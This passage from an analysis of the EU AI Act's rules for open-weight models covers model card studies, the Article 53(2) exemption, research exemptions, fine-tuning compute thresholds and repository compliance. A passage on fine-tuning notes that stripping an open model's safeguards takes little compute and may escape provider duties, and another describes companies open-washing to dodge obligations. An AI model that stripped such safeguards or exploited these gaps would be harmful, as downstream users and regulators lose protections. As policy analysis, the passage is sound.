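Most open-weight developers now publish no training data, so outsiders cannot repeat Thiel's search on their models. People who build on these models must rely on what the developer writes about them. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Of these, 99.6% had a model card and 85% had an explicit licence. About 75% had some safety information, but only 21% referred to an acceptable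 use policy.

The 75% figure is generous because Chae and colleagues searched the cards for safety-related keywords. A card with a warning that the model "may generate harmful content" counts, even without an explanation of what the developer tested or when the safeguards fail. Many cards also omit whether the model was trained on another model's outputs. Without that information, a company that builds on the model cannot tell where the model's behaviors, such as refusing certain requests, come from.

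The position paper had claimed that any successful open source project needs detailed documentation, which suggests that popular models should be better documented. Chae and colleagues found that the number of downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many governance-related keywords a model card contained. The developer's identity mattered much more, with Meta's and Google's cards containing more of these keywords than those for Alibaba's Qwen models. The comparison covers only very popular models and counts words, so it can't rule out a difference between popular and obscure models. Still, the result weakens the case for expecting user demand to produce good safety documentation without a legal duty.

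Licences also do little to restrict how the models are used. About 61% of the 500 models use permissive licences such as Apache 2.0, which grant broad rights to use a model and are hard to reconcile with a separate policy that forbids particular uses. A developer can avoid the conflict by writing the restrictions into the licence itself, as BigScience did with BLOOM.

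## What the final Act adopted and how open developers have responded

Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, five months after the position paper, and the AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. The coalition got two tiers of duties and much of the protection it wanted for shared components, but not the research exemption it wanted for real-world testing. It also got a partial exemption for open general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which its July paper had not requested.

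| Recommendation | What the Act provides | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Define AI components | Recital 103 lists the software and data of an AI system, including GPAI models, and its tools, services and processes | Adopted, but only in a recital |
| Keep collaborative development and repositories outside the Act | Article 2(12) exempts open source systems, with exceptions. Under Recital 103, posting components on an open repository is not in itself monetisation. Article 25(4) frees open components from the duty to assist downstream companies, but not GPAI models | Adopted in part |
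| Support an AI Office that includes open source developers | An AI Office inside the Commission supervises GPAI providers. An advisory forum exists, with no seat reserved for open source | Adopted in part |
| Permit limited real-world testing | Articles 2(6) and 2(8) exempt research and development, but Article 2(8) leaves out testing in real-world conditions | Mostly refused |
| Scale the duties on foundation models | Article 53 covers all GPAI models, and Article 55 adds duties for those with systemic risk under Article 51 | Adopted in altered form |

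These matches do not show that the paper influenced the negotiators. The Parliament's text already contained the AI Office and most of the language on open source, and other people were working on the same provisions. A staff member of the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, claimed responsibility for creating the Act's open source exemption during an earlier job with the EU. The claim appeared in a forum discussion of *Ensuring Open Source AI thrives under the EU's new AI rules*.

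The coalition's proposed tiers would have placed heavier duties on commercial or large-scale models, whereas the Act reserves them for the most capable models, presumed to be those that took more than 10^25 floating-point operations to train. The coalition would have required risk assessment for every foundation model in service or on the market, but the Act requires it only in the upper tier. The requirement for a quality management system, which was the coalition's biggest complaint, does not apply to GPAI models. A two-person startup selling access to a modest model is therefore better off under the Act than under the coalition's own proposal.

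It is still not entirely clear whether volunteers who only upload weights have duties under the Act. A developer places a model on the market only when supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", which suggests that volunteers have none. But Recital 103 makes only the narrower point that using a repository isn't monetisation, and the Commission lists a first upload to a public repository among its examples of placing a model on the market. This matters much less than it did in 2023, because volunteers who counted as providers would probably have two duties instead of the long list in Article 28b.

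The final Act gives public demos less protection. Article 2(12) does not exempt open source systems that are high-risk, involve banned practices or fall under the disclosure rules in Article 50. Those rules can require the developer of a chatbot demo to tell users that they are dealing with AI. Hugging Face's *Open Source Developers Guide to the EU AI Act* (2024) therefore points developers to watermarking tools for the images, audio and other content their demos generate.

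### Which open models Article 53(2) exempts

The duties in Article 53 bind only providers of general-purpose models. Under the indicative test in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model is general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can either generate text or speech or turn text into images or video. A model that can only transcribe speech or play chess is not general-purpose, however much computing power was used to train it.

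The Commission had proposed a different threshold but changed it because its examples included smaller models that academic groups and research nonprofits had trained purely for research. The change helps projects like Pythia, though perhaps not their successors. By the usual rule of thumb, a model with 7 billion parameters exceeds the new threshold after about 2.4 trillion tokens of training, eight times as many as each Pythia model was trained on.

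A provider whose model is general-purpose can then claim the exemption if it meets four conditions:

- **Licence.** Anyone must be free to access, use, modify and redistribute the model. A licence fails if it permits only research or non-commercial use, or requires a separate agreement once a product has too many users.
- **Publication.** The provider must publish the weights and information about the architecture and use of the model, including its capabilities and limitations and what other developers need to integrate it.
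- **No monetisation.** The provider cannot charge for the model, make users buy support to get it, host it only on a site that charges or shows advertisements, or collect personal data in return for access, except strictly for security.
- **No systemic risk.** The model must not belong to the upper tier.

In explaining the licence condition, the Commission first rules out restrictions on use, apart from terms on attribution and on sharing derivatives under similar terms. It later accepts proportionate restrictions in areas where use would pose a significant risk to safety, security or fundamental rights. BLOOM, which took roughly 4 × 10^23 operations to train, has a licence that forbids certain harmful uses. Whether it meets the condition depends on whether each of those restrictions is proportionate, which nobody can know for certain until a regulator or court examines them.

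The monetisation condition settles much of an older worry about Hugging Face. The Parliament's draft treated running a platform that "monetises other services" as a sign of commercial activity. Under the final Recital 103, services count as monetisation when they relate to the AI component itself, and the Commission does not object to optional paid extras. A company can therefore give away a model and sell optional hosting or support for it without losing the exemption.

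Exempt providers do not have to write technical documentation for the AI Office (Article 53(1)(a)) or prepare information for companies that build on their models (Article 53(1)(b)). Exempt providers outside the EU also do not have to appoint a representative there (Article 54(6)).

| Duty | Qualifying open model | Other GPAI model | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | No | Yes | Yes |
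| Information for downstream providers | No | Yes | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU representative, for providers outside the EU | No | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

The two duties that remain, in Article 53(1)(c) and (d), concern training data. Recital 104 explains that an open licence does not necessarily reveal much about the data used to train a model or how its developer complied with copyright law. Keeping these duties is sensible, because the weights do not reveal the training data either.

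The recital explains less fully why models with systemic risk get no relief, stating only that transparency and an open licence are not sufficient reason to excuse them. But the extra duties include testing a model for dangerous abilities and reducing the risks. Publishing the weights does neither, and it makes some of this work harder because the developer cannot recall a model that turns out to be dangerous.

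This rule may have applied to few open models for several years. Hugging Face's 2024 guide cites a Stanford list of eight models estimated to exceed the threshold, including two with downloadable weights, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B. However, a guide from August 2025 gives no examples of open source models with systemic risk, presumably because publishing a model's weights does not make its licence open.

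### Whether open models can disclose less than closed ones

Within days of the political deal, Paul Keller objected to the exemption in Open Future's *A Frankenstein-like approach* (2023), which was based on a leaked text. He welcomed the tiers as very similar to the coalition's and thought they already left open developers enough room, since a well-run open project would produce the basic documentation anyway. But the negotiators had then "bolted" a separate exemption onto the tiers. As a result, an open model could be less transparent and less well documented than a closed one, and companies that wanted to avoid the paperwork had a reason to adopt open licences without open practices. Keller wanted to limit the exemption to AI systems and let the tiers deal with models, but the final Act kept it for both.

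Keller's objection is consistent with the July position paper, which put documentation in the baseline tier, but not with the letter Open Future signed in April 2023, which would have exempted open models from more duties than Article 53(2) does.

Whether his point about documentation holds depends on the reader. A closed provider gives its technical documentation to the AI Office on request and other information to its customers, but the public may see neither. An exempt open provider must publish its weights and a description of the model, so the public often learns more about the open model. The AI Office and downstream companies may learn less, particularly about data. Open Future's *AI Act fails to set meaningful dataset transparency standards* (2024) lists what the exempt provider can leave out, including where the data came from, how the developer cleaned it, and how the developer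 checked it for bias. The public training-data summary covers only part of this. Alek Tarkowski, who wrote the analysis, pointed out that Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral were all released with barely any information about their data, so community norms were unlikely to fill the gap.

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) describes further ways to exploit the exemption, a practice known as open-washing. A company could release a model that is too expensive for almost anyone else to run, or withhold the safety classifiers needed to use it responsibly. It would avoid some duties and gain goodwill while contributing little that others can use. These are hypotheses, and Yew and colleagues found little documentation of companies gaming the Act so far. They also complained that the Act did not define a free and open source licence. The Commission's guidelines, published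 a month later, dealt with much of that complaint by excluding research-only licences and licences with user limits, but they do not require an open model to be cheap to run or to come with safety tools.

Creative Commons was more positive. Its *On Openness & Copyright, EU AI Act Final Version*, written three days before Keller's analysis, called the deal "promising" and the exemption "further breathing room for open source developers". Creative Commons was also relieved that developers would only have to summarise their data sources instead of listing every copyrighted work, as it thought the Parliament's text might require. It mainly criticised the compute threshold, which it considered arbitrary and only loosely related to a model's real-world effects, although regulators could revise the threshold.

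The two organisations agreed about most of the text, including the value of tiers. They differed mainly over whether relief for developers was worth the lost documentation. Creative Commons has a good case for small projects, because the relief saves them real work. Keller's objection is stronger for a large company that publishes weights but little else, because the company can easily produce the documentation and many others may depend on it.

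### Academics who publish their models

*Position* (Wernick and Meding, 2026), a later version of *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices*, argues that neither of the Act's exemptions for scientific research clearly covers a researcher who uploads a model alongside a paper. Article 2(6) excludes models built and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development, but it doesn't mention placing a model on the market. Article 2(8) excludes research and development only until the model reaches the market. Major machine learning conferences encourage researchers to publish their models and code, so researchers may lose the exemption when they follow normal scientific practice and publish.

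The Blue Guide, the EU's general guide to product law, ties commercial activity to a "business related context" and leaves out occasional supplies by charities and hobbyists. Wernick and Meding argue that "commercial" should have a broader meaning in the AI Act because it regulates public authorities and protects fundamental rights as well as physical safety. They would include professional activity, and so potentially university research, despite the objection that academics are not engaged in commerce.

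Hugging Face staff read the law differently. In *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules*, Osborne, Gahntz, Kaffee and colleagues (2025), researchers at Hugging Face, the Mozilla Foundation and the Linux Foundation, say that the Act adds no duties when a developer's main aim is to release a model as a scientific artefact, especially in academic or nonprofit settings. "Main aim" is looser than the "sole purpose" in Article 2(6), but Recital 109 partly supports their reading. It says that the duties of GPAI providers should not extend to people who develop models for scientific research. Researchers would again be relying on a recital, so the weakness that worried volunteers in 2023 partly remains.

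A researcher might choose a research-only licence as a precaution, because it would help show that the model's purpose was scientific. But if a regulator still decided that the researcher had placed the model on the market, the licence would disqualify the model from the open source exemption, and all the duties in Article 53(1) would apply.

Wernick and Meding concede that enforcement is unlikely to focus on research organisations. They are more concerned that university lawyers will advise against publishing. They want the EU to revise the Act or issue an authoritative interpretation. They note that the Commission, in its late 2025 proposal for a Digital Omnibus (a package of amendments to simplify the Act), recognised the need for guidance on the research exemptions.

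### Fine-tuning, compliance and fines

Hugging Face warned in its 2024 guide that people who modify or fine-tune models also need to comply, which would have affected a very large part of the open ecosystem. The Commission's guidelines removed most of this problem. Someone who modifies another developer's model normally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the original took 10^24 operations, a developer could use about 3.3 × 10^23 on fine-tuning before taking on any duties. When the original figure is unknown and cannot be estimated, the limit is a third of 10^23, or a third of 10^25 for a model with systemic risk. Those who cross the limit need to document only their own changes and data.

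The Commission currently expects few modifications to reach this limit. This helps someone adapting a model to Catalan, but it has a drawback for safety. Removing a model's safeguards can take very little computing power, so someone who does this to a powerful open model and shares the result would usually fall well below the limit. The Commission could make an exception, because the one-third figure is only indicative and the underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. However, the guidelines do not discuss this case.

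Osborne and colleagues turn the two remaining duties for developers who are providers into a checklist that draws on the Code of Practice, a voluntary set of measures for demonstrating compliance. The copyright policy includes respecting websites' machine-readable opt-outs, avoiding sites that the EU lists for piracy, taking steps to stop the model from reproducing protected works, and giving rightsholders a contact point. The data summary follows an official template, with Hugging Face's SmolLM3 as a worked example. One summary can cover several models trained on the same data, so a project like Pythia would not need thousands of summaries even if it exceeded the compute threshold.

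These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Providers of models already on the market before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order providers to withdraw them, and fine providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Its guidelines on how it intends to use these powers are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

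The Digital Omnibus, which became law in 2026, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028. It does not appear to have changed Article 53(2) or delayed the fines for GPAI providers. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) still described both as in force that November.

EleutherAI, the coalition's main example of a group that the law might overburden, does not appear to have published the compliance costs it promised in 2023. A project the size of Pythia would now probably have no costs to report.

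### How often Hugging Face repositories mention the Act

Mojica-Hanke and colleagues at the University of Passau collected public models, datasets and demos created on Hugging Face up to 2 September 2026, a month after the fining powers began, and searched about 4.2 million repository cards for the Act's name, number and abbreviation. Two people then classified each of the 2,000 matches. Many were false positives, some because "aia" is also the code for the Arosi language.

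Only 1,394 cards, or 0.033%, actually mentioned the Act. Of these, 1,129 included a statement, often just a sentence or two, that the model complied or that users had to make sure their own use did. In nine, the owner claimed that the Act, or part of it, did not apply. In one of them, the owner cited the 10^23 threshold as part of the Act, but it comes from the Commission's non-binding guidelines.

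Mojica-Hanke and colleagues conclude that the gap between published repositories and documented compliance "requires immediate action". The low percentage is weak evidence for this, because most of the 4.2 million repositories probably have nothing to document under Article 53. They include datasets, demos, small models and fine-tuned copies well below the one-third limit. A percentage of the general-purpose models whose providers have duties under the Act would be more useful, but the study does not estimate how many such models there are.

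Even a provider with duties under the Act does not have to mention it on its model card. It can publish a full training-data summary without naming the Act, and the search would miss it. The Code of Practice encourages providers to publish their copyright policies but does not require it, and the owners of older models have until August 2027 to comply. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues accept that silence does not imply non-compliance. They also suspect that some owners wrongly assume that uploading a model to Hugging Face is enough to qualify for the open source exemption, which is plausible because many repositories lack a licence or a card. Most of the statements that do exist do not explain how the owner complied, so they are weak evidence too.

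In discussions on the site, the owners of Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1 explained that they had deprecated both models partly to tidy up their range and partly "to get ahead of upcoming compliance requirements for the EU AI Act in 2026". Users rarely accused one another of violating the Act. One user opened ten of the 15 discussions alleging that a repository did so, and other users reported that person for spam in three of them.
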